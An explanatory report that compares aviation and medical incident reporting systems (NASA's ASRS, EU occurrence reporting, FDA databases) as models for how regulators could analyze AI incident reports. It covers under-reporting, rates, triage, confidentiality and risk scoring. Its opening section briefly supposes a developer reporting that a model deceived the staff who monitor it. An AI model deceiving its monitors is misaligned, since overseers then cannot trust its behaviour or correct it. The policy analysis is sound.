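# Aviation and medical incident reporting systems as models for analyzing AI incident reports

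## What incident reporting systems do and why AI regulators are looking at them

An incident reporting system collects accounts of accidents, malfunctions and close calls from people who saw them, so that others can study the accounts and prevent similar events. Aviation and medicine have run such systems for decades, and governments are now setting them up for artificial intelligence. Officials will have to decide what to do with the reports they receive, for example when an AI developer reports that one of its models has deceived the staff who monitor it.

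California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in these laws. A deadline for filing a report does not determine what the recipient does with it.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars for advice on governing the technology. The resulting policy report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), makes the case for borrowing from older industries and devotes a full chapter to adverse event reporting. An adverse event is harm or a malfunction that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The report argues that a regulator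 who collects such reports need not list every danger in advance, because rules that define a reportable event by its outcome, such as a death or a large financial loss, will also capture causes that nobody had thought to test for. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, adds that developers know far more than regulators about how their products fail, and that reporting narrows the gap.

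Bommasani and colleagues also count low cost among the attractions of incident reporting, since a developer pays only when something goes wrong and the agency waits for reports to come in. This looks optimistic for the agency. Their chapter cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to replace its seven databases of adverse events, it said it was spending about $37 million a year just to operate them.

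### The life of a report

Somebody has to notice an event before it can be reported, and instruments can help. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance for health services, notes that a flight recorder will flag an aircraft that strays past its altitude limit but will not always show why. The reason comes from further enquiry or from the pilot's own confidential report. AI companies also use automated monitors, but these miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

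Whoever notices an incident then has to decide to report it. WHO calls fear of blame by far the most widely cited influence on whether a reporting system works. Ignorance also matters, and often the witness doesn't think the event counts. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked underreporting of drug reactions to what professionals know and believe.

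The receiving body first logs the report, usually as a set of coded fields (date, place, type of event, outcome) plus a narrative, the reporter's free-text account. The logged report is a claim about what happened. NASA, which runs the main US system for aviation, warns users of *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The FDA likewise cautions that the drug in a report may not have caused the event. WHO observes that a thousand reports in a hospital database may be a thousand opinions that staff formed within minutes of the incident.

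The next step is triage, a quick first reading to decide which reports get full analysis and how soon. Triage is necessary because organizations can receive so many reports. One large hospital in the English Midlands receives 30,000 a year, according to WHO, which adds that most airlines also collect large numbers but still investigate most incidents. A backlog therefore depends partly on funding and partly on which reports an organization asks for. In a comparison reprinted by WHO, the safety researcher Carl Macrae writes that other industries look for reports that are serious, specific or surprising and try not to overwhelm the people reading them, while health services encourage reports of everything and celebrate the total. Gailmard and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues both favor the more selective approach for AI, with reporting that starts with a narrow set of harms.

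The body that analyzes incident reports often lacks the power to fix the hazards they describe, so NASA sends alerts to organizations that can. According to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts in February 2026. The kind of action also matters. Hospital patients around the world once died because staff mistakenly gave them strong potassium solutions. WHO describes how hospitals fixed this by locking the solutions away and issuing them only with special authorization. Circulars and retraining are more common responses, but they are weaker.

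The last step is feedback to the reporter and to everyone else who might meet the same hazard. The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows what can happen without it. On December 1, 1974, the crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

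Few reports get through all these stages. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), traced known cases of harm to hospital patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which inspectors had enough information, and even fewer led to any improvement.

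### Understanding one case, finding a pattern in many

Analysis involves two different tasks. One is to work out what happened in a single case, in what order, and whether the product caused it. The other is to look across thousands of reports for a pattern that no single report reveals.

Investigating a single case in depth can reveal more causes than a first report from the scene could contain. In 2013 a runaway train of 72 tank cars full of crude oil derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and caused a fatal fire. The investigators' chart, which WHO reproduces, traces the disaster to a bad engine repair and too few hand brakes, as well as to weak training at the railway and limited follow-up by the government regulator.

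Even careful experts can misjudge cause in an individual case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* reports that investigators in Harmony Outcomes, a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing which patients were on a placebo. Three of the five had been taking the placebo. A regulator reading a two-paragraph narrative has much less information than those investigators, who saw the patients in person.

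Looking across many reports solves part of this problem. Suppose forty doctors in forty cities each see one patient whose liver fails after taking a new painkiller. Each doctor could reasonably blame bad luck. A regulator with all forty reports has a signal, which is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. Statistical methods can help judge whether forty cases are more than chance would produce. A signal doesn't prove that the link is real, so someone must then check the individual cases or better data.

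An agency that receives a dozen AI incident reports a year can investigate individual cases in detail if it has the necessary interviews, logs and time. But a dozen reports are too few to reveal much about patterns, which requires a large number of consistently coded reports.

### What reaches the agency and what does not

Many systems collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. WHO gives the example of a nurse who connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line and catches the error before the transfusion starts. WHO limits the term to errors that never reach the patient, and classifies a mistaken transfusion of compatible blood as a "no harm incident". The broader definition suits aviation better, since the crew of the airliner that cleared the mountain in 1974 had already carried out the mistake. Near misses are valuable because they expose a hazard before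 it harms anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Reporting may be mandatory or voluntary, and many systems mix the two. US drug manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, while doctors and patients can choose whether to. In Canada, where drug companies and hospitals have legal duties to report, mandatory reporters supplied 93.6% of one year's drug reports, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. But a legal duty does not guarantee reports. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined the records of 500 patients admitted to a Quebec heart and lung hospital from 2018 to 2021 and found 302 serious adverse events. The hospital had reported none of them to the national regulator, either before or after a 2019 law made such reports compulsory.

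Under-reporting is the gap between the events that happen and the events that people report. The standard estimate of its size for drug reactions comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which collected 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

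The variation in under-reporting rates is as much of a problem as the high median, because no standard multiplier can reliably convert a count of reports into the true number of events. If 94% of events go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 events. If 82% go unreported, they represent about 560, and if 98% do, they represent 5,000.

A more recent HHS OIG study found that US hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm events among hospitalized Medicare patients, compared with 86% in its 2012 study. TechTarget calls this an improvement, but some of the difference may come from the method, because the 2012 study looked at incident reporting systems and the newer one counts an event as captured if any hospital surveillance system picked it up. The newer figure also measures whether hospitals knew about an event internally, which is an easier standard to meet than whether a regulator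 learned of it.

All these estimates depend on checking the reports against an independent record, usually the patient's chart. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the log of what it did, which the developer usually holds.

Duplicate reports inflate the count. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same death, and an analyst who doesn't check for duplicates will count three deaths. AI incidents are also hard to count because a single flaw in a model could harm people through hundreds of separate applications. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether to count that as one incident or hundreds.

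### Why a count is not a rate

An analyst needs a denominator to turn a count of events into a rate. The denominator is the amount of use during which the events occurred, such as the number of flights, patients or model sessions. Suppose an AI developer files 100 reports in one quarter and 200 in the next, while use triples from one million sessions to three million. Reports per million sessions fall from 100 to about 67, so the higher count doesn't show that the product became more dangerous.

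Even that is only a rate of reports. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × events per unit of use × share of events reported

An agency usually sees the left-hand side, sometimes knows the amount of use, and rarely knows the share of incidents that are reported. In the table, only that share changes, and the other invented figures stay the same.

| Period | Sessions | Reports | Share of events reported | Actual events | Events per million sessions |
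|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 million | 100 | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second quarter, same share | 3 million | 200 | 5% | 4,000 | 1,333 |
| Second quarter, staff report more readily | 3 million | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 667 |
| Second quarter, staff report less readily | 3 million | 200 | 2% | 10,000 | 3,333 |

The same 200 reports fit a risk that has fallen by two-thirds and a risk that has risen by two-thirds.

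Late in 2023, NASA expected to receive more than 100,000 aviation reports for the year, 52% more than in 2020, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). Part of the rise came from air traffic recovering after the pandemic reduced it in 2020. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA saw the increase as a good sign of pilots' willingness to report problems. NASA may well be right, but the number of reports alone cannot establish that.

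Aviation authorities can calculate a rate for fatal crashes because these crashes are hard to hide and the authorities estimate the hours flown. US general aviation, which is roughly private and recreational flying, had 0.52 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2026 fiscal year up to August 24, according to *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), the newsletter of GAJSC, a joint safety committee. Drug regulators seldom have such a rate for side effects, because they generally don't know how many people were exposed to a drug, and publicity can prompt more reports.

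### The main systems

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential. It began in April 1976 in response to the TWA crash, to identify hazards and alert people who can remove them. NASA says the system has received over 2.3 million reports and generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The European Union requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff to report listed safety events, which European law calls occurrences. National authorities pool the records in a central repository so that analysts can compare risks across countries.

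The FDA runs the largest reporting systems in medicine. FAERS holds reports on drugs, which the FDA searches for side effects that trials missed. The National Library of Medicine counts 7,150,527 events in it from October 2021 to December 2025. MAUDE covers medical devices in the same way, and also accepts reports of malfunctions that have not hurt anyone. In 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace these and its other databases, which together had been receiving about 6 million reports a year. The FDA promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, and scheduled the device reports to move to AEMS in May.

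## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System: expert reading of confidential reports

The crash of TWA Flight 514, which killed all 92 people on board, showed that airlines had no channel for sharing warnings with each other. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the need for a national incident data system had come up as early as 1958, at the hearings on the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA set up a reporting program within five months of the crash.

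### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA launched the program on April 30, 1975, and at first ran it alone. Because the FAA also licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules, pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to it. By August it had signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyze the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, explains that a third party could guarantee anonymity, which would increase the flow of information. NASA understood aviation and had no power over anyone's license. ASRS began work on April 15, 1976.

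The FAA still pays for the system and provides the legal protection that gives people a reason to file. NASA still runs it through a contractor and chooses which hazards to pass on. NASA researchers designed ASRS to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. A regulator that collects incident reports from AI developers and also fines them can't offer that independence.

### What a reporter gets in return

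The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anyone's report and not to use a report in an enforcement action. That promise alone would not reassure many pilots, because the FAA might learn about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft leave its assigned altitude. So the FAA also waives the penalty for a person who has filed a report, on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
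- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they learned of it or should have.

The waiver covers fines and the suspension of a pilot's certificate. The FAA can still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, and under the third condition that finding would rule out another waiver for five years. People can file as many reports as they like.

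Pilots who didn't know they had done anything wrong used to miss the 10-day limit for filing. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes how an FAA inspector would often call several weeks after a flight, when it was too late to file. Many officials granted the waiver anyway, and in 2011 the FAA changed the circular so that the 10 days start when the person knew or should have known of the violation.

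The system's confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA tells people in capital letters on its form not to report them. If someone does anyway, NASA forwards the report with the reporter's name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the confidentiality of other reports under NASA's management.

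NASA (2021) also stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. ASRS removes the names of companies as well as people, so a mechanic who wants the authorities to act against a particular airline has to report elsewhere.

### How NASA processes a report

Most reports now reach NASA through airlines' internal safety programs. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the federal budget office, estimated that ASRS would receive up to 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward about 107,100 of them, 18,660 would come through the ASRS website, and 240 would arrive on paper.

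Two analysts read every report within five working days. During this triage, they give the report a broad category, look for hazards that need an urgent alert, and decide how much further work it should get. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, describes the decision about further work as subjective and says it typically took a little over a day at the time.

Analysts then match reports of the same event and combine them into one record, so the event appears only once in the database. NASA encourages this overlap by asking both pilots on a flight to file separately. A pilot may write that an aircraft appeared from nowhere, while the controller may report that another aircraft had blocked the radio call. With both accounts, an analyst can start to work out why the event happened.

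If something is unclear, the analyst can telephone the reporter. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2011), a presentation by the system's director at the time, says that these callbacks are optional for most reports, but that analysts try to reach every reporter whose account might lead to an alert. The reporter's name and telephone number are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing to claim the waiver. NASA keeps no copy, so analysts have to ask their questions before the strip goes back.

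The analyst then codes the report by filling in standard fields, such as the type of event and the phase of flight, so that others can search for similar cases. The analyst also removes anything that could identify the reporter, other people or the company. In published narratives, an airport often becomes "ZZZ" and a runway "XX". Other identifying details are harder to remove than names. An unusual aircraft at a small airfield might identify its pilot just as well as a name would, so NASA gives the task to people with operational experience. The same problem would be worse in AI, because only a few companies train frontier models and a description of the model could easily reveal the developer.

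After a final check of the coding, the record enters the database and NASA destroys the original, both on paper and in electronic form.

### How many reports get the full treatment

Every report gets a first reading, but most get little further processing. An older, undated InvestigateWest article put the share of fully processed reports at 20%, and Rosenkrans estimates 13% for 2008 to 2011. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Keller and Hooey, 2021) lists 212,800 reports in the public database out of more than 1.78 million received over the life of the program, which suggests a similar share of about 12%. The true share is probably a little higher, since one record can combine several reports. It could also differ for reports filed today.

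At least in 2012, the full database always included reports of near midair collisions, loss of control, critical equipment problems, severe conflicts on the ground and aircraft flying under control toward terrain. Other topics get full processing at the FAA's request, and Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, lists drones, hazardous materials and COVID-19 among them. For the remaining reports, Rosenkrans writes, NASA kept only some of the coded data and not the narrative, so if the analysts missed something, nobody could go back and find it. NASA has since narrowed this gap for private and recreational flying by removing the identifying details from every report and making the text available to the FAA.

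Limited funding is much of the reason for the selection. Connell told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 and that about 10 part-time experts reviewed the reports. The intake expected in 2025 was nearly four times the 32,875 reports NASA received in 1997. According to the 2025 filing, the contract for processing reports costs about $3 million a year, almost all of it for labor, which is roughly $24 per report at the expected intake. Reading each report twice would require nearly 1,000 readings every working day.

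The analysts are hard to replace. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, but bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. By 2021, each had at least ten years of experience in the field. An AI agency would have trouble hiring similar analysts, because AI is a young field and most of the people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them.

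### What NASA does with the reports

The most direct output is the alert. NASA sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones. From 2006 to late 2010, 38% went to manufacturers, 37% to the FAA and 25% to airports. Connell mentions an alert about the flight controls of the MD-80 airliner that NASA issued within 24 hours.

By April 2026, NASA had received 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts based on them. It received 9,881 reports that month, slightly below the usual 10,000, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). The number of alerts has grown more slowly than the number of reports. The table combines figures from Connell, Hooey, AVweb and NASA.

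| Period | Reports received | Alerts issued | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38,116 | 304 | 125 |
| 2009 | 48,986 | 236 | 208 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 160 | 410 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 243 | 437 |
| April 2026 | 9,881 | 52 | 190 |

The analysts may have had less time to look for hazards, or the additional reports may have described hazards that the FAA already knew about. The figures are consistent with either explanation. NASA has issued alerts at a faster pace since 2023, and not only in April. It issued more than 700 between the end of that year and the reporting system's 50th anniversary.

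NASA takes alerts that need discussion to a monthly teleconference with the FAA, the NTSB and others. Hooey says these calls cover about 36 safety items a year. Government bodies can also ask NASA for a "quick response", an analysis of the reports on one topic within two to ten business days. Past topics include flights with similar call signs and drone incidents. NASA had produced only 145 quick responses by the end of 2023.

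Airlines, researchers and journalists have run over 420,000 searches of the public database since it went online in 2006. NASA also searches it automatically after accidents and sends the results to investigators, as it did after an Airbus A320 ditched in the Hudson River.

CALLBACK, the monthly bulletin, shares lessons from the reports with the people who file them. It prints excerpts from narratives and gets about 1.5 million reads a year. In the June 2026 issue, the pilot of a small aircraft describes speeding up for takeoff at a quiet airfield and seeing a white pickup truck on the runway, too close to stop. The pilot lifted off over it. An airport employee had let the driver onto the runway to look for a hubcap. A coded field for "vehicle on runway" would omit these details, as well as the pilot's explanation of why the truck was so hard to see: there was snow on both sides, the runway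 markings had fresh white paint, and the aircraft's raised nose blocked part of the view.

NASA also carries out focused studies, 64 of them by the end of 2023. In a study of wake turbulence that began in 2007, analysts gather details such as the spacing between aircraft and how strong the encounter felt to the reporter. NASA credits ASRS with a part in several major changes, including training crews to work better as a team and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. These claims come from NASA, which runs the program, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

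### From a report to a dimmer runway

The process worked well in the case of runway 17C at Dallas-Fort Worth Airport. NASA received a report that the LED lights set into the runway were too bright. The lights impaired pilots' night vision just as the pilots raised the nose to land, and the glow around the lights was distracting. NASA sent the airport For Your Information notice 2019-88. The notice had to identify the runway so that the airport would know which lights to adjust.

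The airport's operations office worked with air traffic control to test several brightness settings. They told arriving pilots about the test and asked for comments after landing. The pilots agreed on a lower setting, and the airport made it the default.

This case was favorable because the hazard was easy to confirm, the recipient controlled the lights, and the fix needed little more than a new setting. An alert about aircraft with winglets, the upturned tips that some owners add to their wings, did not lead directly to a fix. A pilot had reported that the wings oscillated after light turbulence at 40,000 feet. When the FAA followed up, it found some 40 similar incidents and began a formal process to consider what to do. The pilot's report had prompted a search of other data, which is probably as much as a single report can achieve when the remedy might involve redesigning an aircraft.

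### How often alerts lead to action

NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, so the value of an alert depends on how its recipient responds. Connell's presentation has some of the best available evidence on this. Recipients replied to between 24% and 49% of alerts each year from 1999 to 2009. In every year except 2009, manufacturers replied less often than other recipients. This is discouraging for AI, where the company that built a model is often the only one that can change it.

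Connell also sorted the replies received since 1999 by what the recipient had done. The chart appears to show 989 replies. In 285, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 175 it had started to. In 116, the recipient had begun a fix before the alert arrived, and in 109 it was still investigating. In 78, the recipient accepted the facts but saw no problem, and in 57 it agreed with the alert but could not resolve the issue.

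So nearly half of the replies reported action in response to the alert. But NASA had sent about 2,900 alerts over this period, so it knew of such action for only about one in six. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without writing back, but the count relies on recipients' own accounts and doesn't show whether the fixes worked.

### What the reports cannot show

People choose whether to report to ASRS, and some groups do so far more than others. In April 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,965 reports and mechanics filed 281. In 2008, the year of Connell's workforce figures, the US had nearly as many certificated mechanics as airline pilots. Maintenance is unlikely to be safer than flying by enough to explain this gap. Mechanics may have less to gain from filing, or may notice fewer of their own errors when they make them.

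A change in the rules for air traffic controllers shows how much the number of reports depends on the way people report. Controllers had long been able to file directly with NASA, and their reports made up about 1% of the total. Then the FAA introduced a separate confidential program for them, with its own protections, and NASA began processing copies of its reports in November 2009. Over the next two years, the controllers' share rose to about 10%. An analyst who saw only these counts might have concluded that air traffic control had become much more dangerous.

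The waiver also affects what people report. According to AOPA, pilots often file to qualify for it. They therefore have a stronger reason to report an honest mistake that the FAA might discover, such as entering restricted airspace, than a confusing chart that has not yet led anyone to break a rule. Deliberate violations earn no waiver, so the database presumably contains few of them. The share of reports about a hazard is therefore a poor measure of how common it is, though the narratives are no less useful for understanding it.

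For these reasons nobody can calculate an accident or incident rate from ASRS reports, even though the FAA knows roughly how many flights take place. Charles Billings, who helped develop the ASRS model, argued that its value came from studying the narratives carefully, not from counting events. Researchers have since used software to analyze the narratives in bulk, but software can't correct for incidents that nobody reported.

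### The warnings about Reagan National

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing 67 people. *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades* (Christie, 2025) describes a search of ASRS reports that found at least 15 about airplanes and helicopters flying dangerously close there, going back to 1991. Two of them, from 1991 and 1993, described an accident "waiting to happen". In 2013, a captain reported passing within 200 feet of a military helicopter and wrote that encounters that would alarm pilots elsewhere had become common there.

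A 2015 report came closest to describing the 2025 crash. Controllers had switched a regional jet from runway 1 to runway 33, and about 400 feet above the ground one of its pilots had to take over the controls to avoid a helicopter. The airliner that crashed had also switched from runway 1 to runway 33.

The FAA had other data showing that the problem was larger than fifteen reports in more than thirty years might suggest. FLYING Magazine reports that airliners and helicopters had over 15,000 close encounters around the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, and that 85 of these were extremely close. An analyst needed this data to see how common the encounters were, and the narratives to understand how they happened and what they were like for the crews.

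The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the causes of the crash the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to regularly review the routes and available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. It also lists the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. ASRS was set up after the TWA crash to close this kind of gap.

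Even with protections for reporters, air traffic staff at the FAA feared retaliation, according to a speaker in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's hearing on the crash. The speaker also said that managers often discouraged reporting because it made a facility look bad.

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic along the river after the collision. According to *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026), a National Academies report found in November 2026 that some of the hazards the FAA and the Army had failed to assess properly before the crash remained.

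## European aviation occurrence reporting: mandatory reports, shared coding and a common risk score

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires an airline that receives a safety report from one of its pilots to analyze the event, fix any problem it finds and tell a regulator about the risk. NASA, by contrast, can warn an airline about a hazard but can't make it respond. The regulation defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so if nobody corrects it. This includes both crashes and cracked parts that mechanics find in the hangar.

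The regulation replaced a 2003 directive that required member states to collect and share reports. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the directive contained no rules on analyzing the reports. Member states had also interpreted the directive differently, so some collected far more reports than others.

### Who has to report

The duty to report falls on individuals: captains, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, technicians who look after navigation equipment, and ground handlers, including those who fuel or de-ice aircraft.

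A separate regulation lists the types of event they must report, in four groups: flight operations, technical faults and maintenance, air navigation, and airports and ground services. The list helps witnesses who aren't sure whether to report an event. Gliders, balloons and other simpler aircraft have a shorter list. A list for drones is coming, according to *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), a presentation by a risk manager at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

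People normally report to their employer, which passes the report to the national aviation authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the company. The table shows the timetable.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The person reports to the employer | 72 hours after learning of the occurrence |
| The employer reports to the authority | 72 hours after learning of the occurrence |
| The employer sends preliminary results and planned action | 30 days after the person's report |
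| The employer sends final results | In principle, three months after notification |
| The national authority copies the report to the European database | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

The two 72-hour periods can run one after the other, so an authority may first hear of an event six days after it happened. The last deadline runs only from the date a report enters the national database, and the regulation sets no time limit for that step.

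Every company, every member state and EASA must also run a voluntary channel, which is open to people outside the listed professions and to reports of hazards that have not yet caused an event. A company only has to pass on the voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk, unless a member state requires it to send them all.

### The duty to analyze

The company must look for the hazard behind an event or a group of similar events, decide what to change, make the change and monitor whether it works. It must also tell its staff what it did, because people are more willing to report if they can see a result.

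An airline is well placed to analyze its own incidents because it can interview the crew and look up the maintenance records, while a regulator may have only a short narrative. But the airline is also investigating itself, and it may prefer an explanation that calls for a cheap fix. An AI developer that analyzed its own incidents would be in the same position.

The European Union partly addresses this conflict of interest. Each company must appoint people to handle reports independently, and if the company's fix is inadequate, the authority must make sure it does more. But the 30-day deadline applies only if the company's own analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk. A company that finds none doesn't have to send results unless the authority asks for them.

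### Just culture

People who must report their own mistakes need some protection from the consequences. The regulation relies on a just culture, in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

Employers may not penalize staff based on what a report contains. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, authorities may not use a report against the person who filed it. Member states also may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it. This last protection is narrower than the American waiver, which can cover a violation that the FAA discovered itself. But European protection is broader in that it also covers colleagues mentioned in the report.

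These protections have two exceptions. One is willful misconduct. The other is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if it causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. If a mechanic forgets to tighten a bolt and later reports it, the employer can't discipline the mechanic for what the report reveals. A mechanic who knowingly signed for an inspection that never happened would probably lose the protection.

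National criminal law can override the ban on proceedings, and the regulation leaves injured parties free to sue, so a pilot can't be certain that an honest report won't lead to a court case. Aviation authorities have to agree in advance with the justice authorities on how to balance prosecutions against the need to keep receiving reports. Member states may give reporters more protection than the regulation requires.

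Each company must write internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each state must have a body that hears complaints about violations. Only designated staff at the company normally see the reporter's name, and no personal details may enter the national database. This is weaker than ASRS's confidentiality, because people at the reporter's own company know who filed the report.

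### One database and one set of codes

National authorities store and share their reports using ECCAIRS 2, the second version of the European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems. EASA develops and operates this web-based software. Its codes come from the International Civil Aviation Organization's ADREP taxonomy, so analysts in Finland and Portugal can describe the same kind of event in the same way.

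Each record must include a headline, the date and place, the class and category of occurrence, the type of event, a narrative and a risk classification. Whether other fields are required, such as the aircraft model and the phase of flight, depends on the event. An authority may enter "unknown" if the reporter left something out, but it is supposed to avoid doing so and to fill any gaps later.

Authorities must also check that the stored record matches the information they first received. EASA (2024) says it codes and validates its own reports, then checks their quality and, where necessary, investigates with help from experts. The finished records go to the European Central Repository, which combines the reports of all member states.

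The repository was much less useful under the old directive. The law then required removing so much identifying detail that, according to the European Commission (2012), the authorities could not read the description of what had happened. Some states also held back data because they feared others would use it to compare their safety records. The current regulation gives aviation regulators and accident investigators in the EU full online access, and forbids them to use the reports to assign blame.

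Everyone else has to apply for data. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers can usually get details only about their own equipment, operations or field, and anything else comes in aggregated or anonymized form. Individual pilots can get only information related to their own work. Journalists are not among those who may apply, so a European reporter could not repeat the ASRS search that found the old warnings about Reagan National Airport. Each state publishes a yearly safety review for the public and may also publish anonymized reports.

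### Scoring what could have happened

The repository receives too many records for anyone to study each one closely, so the regulation also called for a common way to rank them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out that method, the European Risk Classification Scheme. It gives each event a letter for how bad the worst likely accident would have been and a digit from 0 to 9 for how much protection remained against that accident.

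To find the letter, the analyst first picks the type of accident that the event was most likely to lead to. The scheme has ten such types, called key risk areas, including airborne collision, collision on runway and ground damage. The analyst then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the size of the aircraft. An aircraft of any size over a heavily populated area goes in the top category.

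To find the digit, the analyst goes through eight weighted safety barriers in a fixed order, from the design of the aircraft to last-second luck. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would probably have worked. Earlier barriers don't count, because the event had already got past them. The sum, from 0 to 18, converts to a barrier score from 0 to 9, and a low score means the accident was close.

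The letter and digit give the event a color: red for high risk, yellow for elevated risk and green for low risk. They also give it a numerical value, so analysts can add up the risk of many events. The value rises tenfold each time the barrier score falls by one.

| Severity | Possible deaths | Red barrier scores | Yellow barrier scores | Green barrier scores | Value at barrier score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
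| X | More than 100 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 | 10,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 | 5,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–9 | 1,000 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–9 | 100 |
| E | None | None | 0–1 | 2–9 | 10 |

A further letter, A, is for events that could not have led to an accident, and its value is zero.

### A worked example: the snowplow on the runway

In an invented near miss, an airliner with 150 passengers is about to land on a winter afternoon. The controller has forgotten that a snowplow is still on the runway and clears the crew to land. An alarm in the tower warns of the conflict, the controller tells the crew to abort the landing, and the aircraft climbs away. Nobody is hurt, and the aircraft is undamaged.

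The most likely accident was a collision on the runway. The airliner carries more than 100 passengers, so the severity is X. The analyst then assesses the barriers:

| Barrier | Weight | Assessment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Came before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Came before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Came before the stopping barrier | 0 |
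| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | Came before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems and action on them | 3 | Stopped the event | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Remaining (assumed) | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Failed (assumed) | 0 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable to runway collisions | 0 |

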